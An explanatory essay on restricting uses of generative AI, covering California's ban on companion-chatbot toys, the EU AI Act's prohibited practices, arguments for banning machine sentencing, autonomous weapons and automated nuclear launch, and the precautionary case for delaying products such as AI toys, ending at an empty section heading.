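# Restricting where generative AI may be used: which uses to prohibit and how edge cases are found

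## What a use restriction is, and why general-purpose AI is hard to restrict

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 867, which bans making or selling toys that contain a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The ban does not cover customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses, or the underlying models. The press release *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's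 office, describes teddy bears that run on the same technology as chatbots such as Grok, and the bill does not stop Californians from using that technology on a phone or at work.

A use restriction is a rule that prohibits or sets conditions on using an AI system for a particular purpose or in a particular setting, while leaving the same technology available for other uses. The purpose and setting together make up a use case, such as tutoring pupils or drafting police reports. Governments, schools, employers and AI developers all write use restrictions. Many recent ones concern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request.

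Use restrictions differ from limits on building AI. A rule that capped the computing power for training a model, or halted training altogether, would apply whatever the model was for. Use restrictions apply later, when somebody sells a system or puts it to work. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, roughly follows this division by exempting research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the EU executive's non-binding interpretation of the Act, give the example of developers who experiment with techniques that might count as unlawful manipulation in a consumer product. The developers may continue as long as the work stays in the laboratory. A town that tests live facial recognition on volunteers at a street carnival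 is working outside the laboratory, so the ordinary rules apply unless it uses one of the Act's special testing schemes.

### The forms a restriction takes

SB 867 bans sales, so it binds manufacturers and shops. A family that already owns a talking bear may legally keep it. A ban on use binds whoever runs the system. For example, the AI Act allows companies to sell live facial recognition systems but prohibits police from using them in public places, with a few exceptions.

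Other bans apply to a setting or a profession. EU law forbids employers and schools to use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, but leaves emotion recognition lawful in other places. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* reserves therapy for qualified people. According to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a notice from the state's licensing regulator, IDFPR, nobody may use AI to make therapeutic decisions, but licensed professionals may use it for administrative and supplementary support.

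Legislators also restrict AI by age group or product feature. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed child-protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions. Such limits leave the chatbot on the market but change how it works for some users.

A moratorium is a ban with an end date, meant to allow time to gather evidence or develop safeguards. Only legislatures and regulators can impose one on a whole market, but a school or company can suspend a tool on its own premises.

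Private organizations mostly restrict AI use through contracts and internal rules. An AI developer publishes an acceptable use policy, a binding list of what users may not do with its models, and can close the account of a customer who breaks it. Schools and employers set rules for their pupils and staff. These private rules apply in addition to public law and cannot override it. The European Commission expects AI companies to exclude prohibited uses in their terms of use, but an employer who uses AI to infer workers' emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's contract doesn't mention it.

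Most rules combine several of these forms. SB 867 is a ban on sale, a restriction by age group and a moratorium. It also depends on a product feature, because it would arguably not cover a toy whose chatbot could not sustain a relationship.

### What the EU banned first

The best-known list of banned uses is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. A prohibited practice, in the Act's vocabulary, is a use on that list. It began with eight:

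- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone;
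- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or security-camera footage;
- inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by their biometric data to work out their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life;
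- identifying people remotely and in real time, by face or other bodily features, for law enforcement in public places, with narrow exceptions.

Offenders face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

Six of the eight practices on the original list concern scoring, prediction or biometrics, for which companies were already selling dedicated software when the European Commission drafted the law. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) dates the proposal to 21 April 2021. That was more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rules for general-purpose models entered the text only during the negotiations. A chatbot can still violate the bans on manipulation and exploitation, and the Commission uses a manipulative chatbot as an example. But the original list doesn't name companion toys, AI tutors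 or therapy chatbots. The Commission now counts nine practices, because EU legislators added AI "nudification", the first entry aimed specifically at generated content, with effect from December 2026.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to restrict

A restriction has to bind somebody, and the AI Act defines two main candidates, providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, in the course of its work or service. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from the firm that built it, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A person who chats with a model for private reasons is neither a provider nor a deployer.

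This division works fairly well for a single-purpose product. The provider of exam-marking software states what the software is for in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act calls this the intended purpose, and legislators who object to it can ban it by name. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that the provider should have expected from ordinary human behaviour. Exam-marking software has few likely misuses.

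A general-purpose model can serve many uses that its developer did not choose in advance. The Act defines it as a model general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and one that other companies can build into their own products. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that a company can adapt the same base model to very different work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task, or simply by giving it written instructions. Some of these uses raise familiar regulatory concerns. A language model that ranks job applicants may discriminate, as older hiring software may, and a rule about hiring can cover both. But the paper argues that generative uses taken together share no single regulatory aim. A law aimed at the model would have to cover hiring, homework and bedtime stories at once, so the paper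 doubts that the model is the right place to regulate.

Suppose someone gives a general-purpose model a short video and asks what the person in it is feeling. An autistic man at home might ask this about a clip of a friend, to understand a conversation that went badly. His use is personal, so the AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to him. A doctor might ask it about a patient while working towards a diagnosis. That can also be lawful, although the EU's rules on medical devices may then apply. A manager might ask it about a member of staff after a video meeting, which is prohibited unless a medical or safety reason justifies it. All three could word the request identically, and the model might give them the same answer. The facts that determine whether the use is lawful, such as who is asking and why, are all outside the conversation.

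In its discussion of emotion recognition, the European Commission accepts that a provider may not be able to know the context in which a customer uses the function, or whether an exception covers that use. It therefore asks the provider only to exclude the prohibited use in its terms, explain the limits in its instructions, and act if it learns that a particular customer is breaking them. Any checks must stop short of general monitoring of what customers do. These duties are modest and leave most of the responsibility with the deployer.

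Providers cannot reliably identify prohibited uses by reading requests more carefully, because the same request can have an innocent or a malicious purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to a chatbot's guardrails, pairs the same query with one scenario of each kind. For example, a question about current travel restrictions might come from somebody planning a holiday or somebody hoping to enter a country illegally. The study labels a request ambiguous when both readings are reasonable. A model that refused all such requests would turn away the holidaymaker, while one that answered them all would sometimes help somebody enter a country illegally. Asking users to state their purpose does not reliably resolve the ambiguity, because they can lie.

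Lawmakers who list prohibited uses have a similar problem. The European Commission calls its examples indicative and says that Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. It also reads the word "use" in Article 5 to cover any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, foreseeable or not. That reading covers a deployer who finds a new way to do something already on the list, but not a harmful use that the list doesn't describe.

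General-purpose AI can still be restricted, but these difficulties push rule-writers to base rules on things an outsider can observe, such as a product on a shelf, a workplace, a professional licence or a user's age, rather than on the user's purpose. For example, an inspector can check compliance with SB 867 by buying a toy bear and talking to it. But the ban applies to the toy, so it doesn't cover a child who has the same conversation with an app on a tablet, though other laws may.

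### Two kinds of edge case

An edge case is a use that a rule's wording leaves in doubt or one that its writers did not foresee, and these are different problems.

Sometimes people agree on what a product does but disagree about whether the wording of a restriction covers it. An earlier version of SB 867 defined toys as products for play by children under 18. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that this definition was broad enough to cover tutoring tools and learning platforms with play built into them. Legislators later lowered the age to 16, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show. That brought fewer products within the ban but did not resolve the objection about tutoring. A plush animal that teaches spelling to seven-year-olds through games, and remembers each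 child from one day to the next, is still hard to classify as either a toy with a companion chatbot or a teaching aid. A better definition, official guidance or a court ruling could settle the matter, because the use itself is not in dispute.

Careful wording does not help with a use that the drafters never considered. Therapy by chatbot is close to an example at EU level. In May 2026 the European Commission published its first yearly review of the prohibited and high-risk lists, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, called self-help therapy chatbots the problem that the Commission could not classify, and noted that it had marked them for monitoring. The use was not wholly unforeseen, since people confided in much simpler programs decades ago. But the drafters had no reason to think that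 millions of people would have a fluent chatbot to confide in on their phones, supplied by companies that had mostly built it for something else.

The European Commission reports that when governments were consulted for the review, after the law was in force, most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the prohibited list. They said that enforcement had not yet begun and that they had few concrete cases to judge by. Reading a rule closely can reveal disputes about where its boundary lies, but an unforeseen use usually has to happen before anyone can identify it.

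### Four views on restricting uses

People who disagree about restrictions on generative AI mostly hold one of four positions. Some hold that certain uses are wrong however well the system performs. The European Commission takes this view of the practices listed in Article 5 of the AI Act, which it says violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". Others take a precautionary view, which puts the burden of proof on the seller and keeps a use off the market until evidence or a safeguard justifies it. Senator Steve Padilla's office defended SB 867 on these grounds, saying the bill "hits the pause button". A third group would allow risky uses on conditions such as testing and human oversight, as the AI Act does for uses it classes as high-risk. Opponents of restriction answer that bans also block useful products and leave the hard questions unresolved. The Reason Foundation argued that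 California's toy ban only postpones the safety problem, since legislators will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when it expires.

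## The case for banning some uses however well the system performs

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. One version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychiatrist by answering whatever the user typed with a follow-up question. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that some of Weizenbaum's colleagues told the program their secrets and asked for privacy while doing so. He was more troubled when psychiatrists then began to suggest using such programs with real patients.

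Weizenbaum replied with a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described its subject as the immorality of giving computers work that only humans ought to do. Weizenbaum's examples included judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. He granted that computers could make both and might get some of them right. But he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, that computers "ought not be given such tasks", because they would reach their answers on grounds that no human being should accept.

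Elsewhere in the book Weizenbaum argued more cautiously that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. That objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise machine, whereas his stronger claim would still apply to a model that outscored every judge in the country. Philosophers and lawyers who share the stronger view have mostly defended it by appealing to accountability, dignity or the value of human relationships.

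### Accountability

People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does, because they assume that one of them could have foreseen it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this assumption fails for machines that learn. If nobody can predict, even in principle, what a system will do, it is unfair to hold its maker or operator responsible. Unless society stopped using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, it would face a responsibility gap, in which nobody could fairly be held responsible for some harms.

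Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, took the option that Matthias had dismissed, at least for weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, which would be a war crime if a pilot did it. His argument has four premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
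2. The designers cannot answer for this attack if they warned the army that the machine might choose targets they had not foreseen.
3. The commander cannot, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that does not suffer.

It follows that no army may use such a weapon. Sparrow's argument exempts simple weapons, because they behave predictably and whoever fires them can answer for the result. It also exempts any machine with the full moral capacities of a person, because that machine could answer for itself.

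Critics have mostly disputed the premises about the commander and the machine. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he did not choose the victim, and a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon seems to be in much the same position. The philosopher Michael Robillard argued in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the view is incoherent because it credits the weapon with genuine decisions but no responsibility for them. On his account, either the weapon is a product of many human decisions and the people who made them share the responsibility, or it is a genuine agent and can bear the responsibility itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and disputes the claim that punishing a machine is pointless. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats whether the responsibility gap exists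 as an open question.

Sparrow's defenders have a good reply to the dog example. The dog's owner is at fault for being reckless, but a commander who tested the weapon thoroughly and had every reason to trust it was not reckless, so the soldiers' families still have nobody to hold responsible. Better performance makes this problem worse, because it makes relying on the weapon more reasonable and the commander harder to blame.

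Compensation would not fill the responsibility gap either, because being responsible involves more than paying for damage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four such gaps. It may be impossible to find anyone who is culpable, anyone who can explain what the system did, or any official who can account for it to the public. The people who build and run the system may also lose their sense of duty to prevent harm.

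The lack of an explanation matters most in criminal sentencing. Suppose a court system lets a model set prison terms. The justice minister can answer for buying the model, and its developer can answer for how well it performed in tests, but neither can tell a particular defendant why she got eight years when another got five. A judge who sets a sentence can explain it, and an appeal court can examine the reasons.

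Nuclear launch is an awkward case for the argument from accountability. If a government connected its missiles to an automated system, everybody would know which leaders had approved it, but after a nuclear war there might be nobody left to hold them responsible. Accountability can still restrain leaders beforehand, since a president who must personally give the order may hesitate. That is a reason to keep a person in the decision, but it depends on a prediction about how leaders behave, and Sparrow's argument about war crimes needed no such prediction.

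### Dignity and the right to a human decision

A correct decision can still wrong the person it affects. According to the dignity argument, whoever decides to condemn or kill someone must recognise him as a person and understand what the decision will do to him. A machine that processes his data has no such understanding. Letting a machine condemn or kill him therefore treats him as an object, even if a human would have reached the same result.

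Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a broad version of this idea. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Shany (2023) examines whether a right to a human decision meets the standards by which earlier rights gained acceptance in international human rights law. These standards include moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

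The best-known critic of the right to a human decision is the American legal scholar Aziz Huq. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined why citizens might claim this right against the state and found that none of the reasons justified a general right. Citizens want accurate decisions, but machines are sometimes more accurate. They also want reasons and a chance to take part, which can be provided in other ways. Huq thought the evidence tentatively favoured a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the general point and suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) is equally critical of Article 22, which he thinks has secured neither accuracy nor dignity. He wants the law to foster people's agency by means other than a human in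 the loop.

Huq's criticism seriously weakens the case for a right to a human decision whenever a public body decides something significant, but it weakens the case for a ban on machine sentencing alone less. A criminal sentence, unlike a tax assessment, expresses the community's condemnation of what the defendant did. A defender of the ban can argue that only a member of that community can condemn the defendant, while accepting Huq's criticism for most welfare decisions.

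Sparrow developed the dignity argument for weapons himself, in *Robots and respect* (2016). He conceded that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets is, in at least some settings, stronger than critics had allowed, but argued that killing by machine still fails to respect the enemy's humanity. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in a paper of the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), that ordinary weapons are no more respectful, since a cruise missile conveys nothing to the people it kills. They think sending machines into a battle is compatible with respect if soldiers could permissibly fight it and the machines would kill fewer civilians. With Bradley Strawser, they had themselves argued against autonomous weapons on the different ground that no programmer can reduce moral reasoning to code.

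The dignity argument adds least to the case for a ban when the use is nuclear launch, because a president who orders a strike on a city does not consider its inhabitants individually either. At most, a defender of the argument can say that whoever orders so many deaths should be able to grasp what those deaths mean.

### Goods that depend on another person's attention

A friend's visit to someone in hospital is valuable partly because the friend chose to come. A recording of the same words would pass on any useful news but would not be a visit. The relationship argument generalises from cases like this to the claim that some goods consist partly in another person's attention, which a machine cannot supply. Replacing the person with a machine would therefore take the good away, even if everything measurable stayed the same.

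This was close to Weizenbaum's complaint about psychiatry. Trials can show whether a therapy chatbot relieves symptoms, but not whether a patient loses something by having no human listener. Illinois's law reserving therapy for qualified people fits the argument, although someone who cared only about safety could also support it.

The argument supports prohibition only if machines also displace the people who would otherwise have listened, or deceive users about what they are getting. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot because he cannot get a therapist does not lose a therapist's attention by doing so. Lacking something valuable is not usually grounds for a ban either; eating alone lacks company, but it is legal. Weizenbaum raised a version of the worry about displacement when he wondered how psychiatrists who came to see themselves as rule-following information processors would view their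 patients.

The argument has some force in a courtroom. A defendant who expresses remorse, or a victim who describes an injury, is addressing a judge who can respond with mercy or anger. A model could use the statement to adjust the sentence correctly without anybody having listened. But this supports a right to a hearing more clearly than it supports having a judge calculate the sentence. In war, Sparrow's idea of respect includes a thin relationship between enemies, in which each side recognises that it is fighting people, but nuclear launch involves no relationship that automation could damage.

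### Do the arguments condemn too much?

People already accept many automated decisions. Bank software blocks suspicious card payments, and speed cameras trigger fines. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor selecting each one. If delegating decisions to machines were wrong in itself, all of these systems would have to be banned.

The accountability argument fits these examples best. A speed camera predictably applies a limit that officials chose, so the officials can answer for the fine. The gap that Matthias described arises only when nobody can foresee what the machine will do. The argument is therefore narrower than it first appears, because it allows a great deal of automation, as well as a sentencing formula simple enough for a legislature to write down and defend.

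People who defend bans on grounds of dignity have to distinguish between kinds of decision. Blocking a payment card doesn't condemn anyone, and shooting down an uncrewed missile kills nobody. A line drawn at killing and criminal punishment is fairly clear, and it explains why people can accept most automation while objecting to some. The line is harder to draw for less serious decisions. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an Estonian project for software that would decide contract claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was building a robot judge, but the example still shows the difficulty. A small contract claim condemns nobody and the loser could appeal to a person, yet losing €7,000 can hurt a poor household more than a short driving ban would.

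Landmines are a harder case for defenders of a ban. A mine kills whoever steps on it and is less selective than any autonomous drone, yet armies have used mines for generations. Defenders can answer that accepting mines was a mistake. Most governments have renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, mainly because the mines maim civilians.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake during an operation and an autonomous weapon would kill six. A government that bans the weapon because nobody could be held accountable for the six deaths is accepting four more deaths so that somebody can be held accountable for all ten. Put this way, the accountability argument looks very hard to defend, because the four additional people would presumably rather live than have someone held accountable for their deaths.

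Defenders can reply that moral rules often have harmful consequences of this sort. Courts refuse confessions obtained by torture, even true ones, and some guilty people go free as a result. This reply makes the ban coherent, but it also makes the harm explicit. A defender who thinks no number of lives could outweigh the principle holds a much more extreme view than one who treats it as a strong presumption that enough evidence would defeat.

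Another reply is that the comparison often assumes an agreed measure of error. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common inference that machines decide better because humans are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that the comparison leaves out. This is persuasive for sentencing, because nobody has a list of correct sentences to mark a model against. Researchers can check whether a model matches past judges or predicts reoffending, but it could do both well and still hand out unjust sentences. The reply is weaker for targeting, where everybody agrees that bombing a family by mistake is an error, and investigators can count such errors at least sometimes.

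There is almost no record from which to estimate error rates for nuclear launch, and the main argument for automating it need not concern accuracy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, discuss how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The underlying idea, long established in deterrence theory, is that a threat is more believable if the person making it has given up the power to back down. On that reasoning, automation helps because it removes the human who might refuse. A defender of human control wants to keep that possibility of refusal, even if that weakens the threat somewhat.

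### What governments have agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last revised in July 2026, collects statements from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea.

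The promises vary in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which on its face covers both the analysis that reaches a leader and the launch. The Trump administration reaffirmed a human role in both in May 2026. In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress used narrower wording that concerns human action in executing the president's decisions. Russia speaks of a decisive role for human judgement, and China wants humans to bear ultimate responsibility. According to the Arms Control Association, these governments had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle.

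Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step, though they describe progress as generally modest. They also report that AI for nuclear operations is a low priority at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

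Nuclear powers have been less willing to support the principle at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which concerns AI in the systems that control nuclear forces and carry launch orders. The resolution demands human control and oversight until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

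Four of those six opponents had already promised something similar on their own, so their objection seems to be partly to outside supervision. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Klare sees the US vote on nuclear systems as consistent with that view.

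No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Support for action on them is wide. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. But governments have been negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

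Before the convention's conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to American and Russian opposition. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already had limited use in war.

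### Is a human signature enough?

Military planners distinguish a human in the loop, who must select and authorise each target, from a human on the loop, who can stop an attack but need not approve it. Whether putting a human in the loop answers all the arguments for a ban depends on what that person does.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows the problem in a civilian office. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign the decision. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, which is probably too little time for a referee to read the transcript of a contested hearing.

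The referee's signature identifies someone to blame, which is the least that accountability requires. But blaming her for an error buried on page forty would be rather unfair, and she could not honestly give the claimant reasons of her own for the decision. The signature does even less to meet the dignity argument. If a hearing is valuable because someone listens, a signature does not provide that, since possibly nobody has thought about the claimant at all.

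Article 22 of the GDPR has the same weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review afterwards. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning of incoming missiles would be in a far worse position than the Nevada referee. He could comply with the narrower American wording by giving the order personally, even if he had no independent way to check the warning.

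Defenders of human decisions therefore ask for more than a signature. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, for "meaningful human control". In practice, the person in charge would need time to decide, information that does not all come from the machine, and real freedom to refuse. Russia opposes using the term in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The objection is partly fair, since nobody has settled how much time or information would be enough. But a plan can clearly fall short even without an exact threshold. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who agreed with the machine could simply sign, while one who disagreed would have to rewrite the decision, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

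## The case for banning a use until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of a precautionary ban want products such as talking bears and AI tutors kept off the market until somebody has shown that they are safe. They accept that these products may turn out to be harmless, or even good for children, and in that case they would lift the ban. Weizenbaum went further and wanted to keep computers out of psychiatry however good they became at it.

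Supporters of a ban argue that when a company sells a new product before anyone knows whether it is safe, its customers are the ones harmed if it is not. Adults can sometimes protect themselves by reading reviews or giving up a product that makes them feel worse, but a four-year-old with a talking bear cannot. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here" in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Parents can help, but they do not hear most of the conversations a child has with a toy in a bedroom. The company knows how it built the toy, can pay for tests and keeps the profit. On this view, the company should have to show that the toy is safe, rather than leaving parents to show that it is dangerous.

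American law already requires a drug company to give the regulator evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Toymakers have to meet standards for known hazards, such as lead and small parts, but they do not need approval for a new kind of toy. A precautionary ban treats a chatbot toy more like a drug, keeping it off the market until it is shown to be safe.

### The precautionary principle

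The general form of this argument is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage, but it doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, which puts that burden on whoever proposes the risky activity.

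More than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). They asked both companies to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show that the toys are safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because restrictions carry risks too. A regulator that approves drugs slowly protects some patients from bad drugs but leaves others to die waiting for good ones. A ban on AI toys could do similar but less serious harm, since a talking bear might help a shy child practise speaking. Even the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), whose toy tests California's legislators cited, accepts that possibility.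 According to The National (2025), it referred to research in which chatbots had helped children improve their language and literacy. A toymaker cannot prove that selling the bear will harm no child, and a legislature cannot prove that banning it will harm no child. If the toymaker must provide such proof, the legislature should have to as well.

Sunstein thought people overlook this because some risks come to mind more easily than others. A stuffed animal that gives advice on bondage is more likely to make the news than a child who missed out on some speaking practice.

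The objection defeats the strong version as a rule for all decisions. The best reply is to apply the principle only under specified conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls's account of when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. The people deciding must have no reliable probabilities, they must care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they cannot accept. Gardiner added that those outcomes must be realistic, so that an imaginary disaster does not justify a ban. Under these conditions the principle no longer forbids everything, because the cautious option has no comparably terrible outcome. Sunstein himself accepts a special rule for catastrophic risks.

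Chatbot toys meet some of these conditions better than others. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how years of talking to one will affect a child, and most families would give up little by waiting, because they can buy other toys. But it is debatable whether the likely harms are unacceptable. A toy that helps a child find matches could contribute to a death, while the harm from one that leaves a child slightly worse at making friends would be serious but not catastrophic, and the child might recover. The case for precaution is weaker for an AI tutor that works well, since a pupil who has fallen behind could lose a good deal by waiting.

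### What a year's wait is worth

Gardiner's conditions suggest when to be cautious, but not how long to wait or what the wait should achieve. A rough calculation with invented numbers helps. Suppose a product is worth 100 to society if it is safe, and a year's delay reduces that value by 10%. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the product is harmful, in which case it brings no benefit and does harm of size H.

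| Choice | If safe (95%) | If harmful (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −H | 95 − 0.05H |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, release only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 90 | −H | 85.5 − 0.05H |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting to find out whether the product is safe is better than releasing it now when 85.5 is greater than 95 − 0.05H. This is true when the harm, H, exceeds 190, nearly twice the whole benefit of a safe product. The threshold depends heavily on the chance of harm, falling to 40 if the chance is 20% and rising to 990 if it is 1%. A longer ban needs a bigger harm to justify it. If a five-year ban removed half the product's value, the threshold at a 5% chance would be 950.

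Since nobody knows the real chance that a chatbot toy is harmful, a government might prefer to guess how bad the harm would be and then calculate how likely it would have to be to justify a delay. If the harm would be ten times the value of a safe product, a year's wait is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%. Legislators may be able to agree that the chance is higher than that even if they cannot agree on a figure.

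H includes only the harm that happens before somebody notices the problem and withdraws the product. This is why irreversible harm matters so much to the argument. If a toy frightens children within a week, parents will complain, and the company can withdraw it, having learned that it was harmful before it did much damage. But if the damage appears only when the children are teenagers, H includes all the harm done in the meantime to every child who owned the toy.

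The precautionary argument is weakest in the third row of the table, where a year of waiting reveals nothing. That outcome is worse than releasing the product at once by 9.5, however large the harm. For harms above 1,900, never releasing the product is better than either, but that supports a permanent ban. Between 190 and 1,900, the case for a temporary ban depends entirely on learning something during the wait. If the wait has only an even chance of revealing the truth, the threshold for a temporary ban doubles from 190 to 380, and with a one-in-five chance it rises to 950.

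A total ban can easily prevent that learning. A company that cannot sell a toy has no customers for researchers to study, and less reason to pay for research itself. Waiting then helps only if evidence comes from other sources, such as small pilots, laboratory studies, or places without a ban.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if companies or regulators use the time to make the product safer. Padilla gave this reason for California's toy ban in a statement reproduced in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill, saying he wanted time to modernise the safeguards before children received the toys. In the invented example, a year's work that halved the chance of harm would make waiting worthwhile once the harm exceeded 290, even if nobody learned whether the original product was safe. The Reason Foundation objects that a total ban removes the incentive to do this work, since no level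 of safety makes the toy legal to sell. This overstates the effect of a ban in one or two American states, because toymakers can still compete for customers in the others. It would be a better objection to a national ban.

### What the toy tests found

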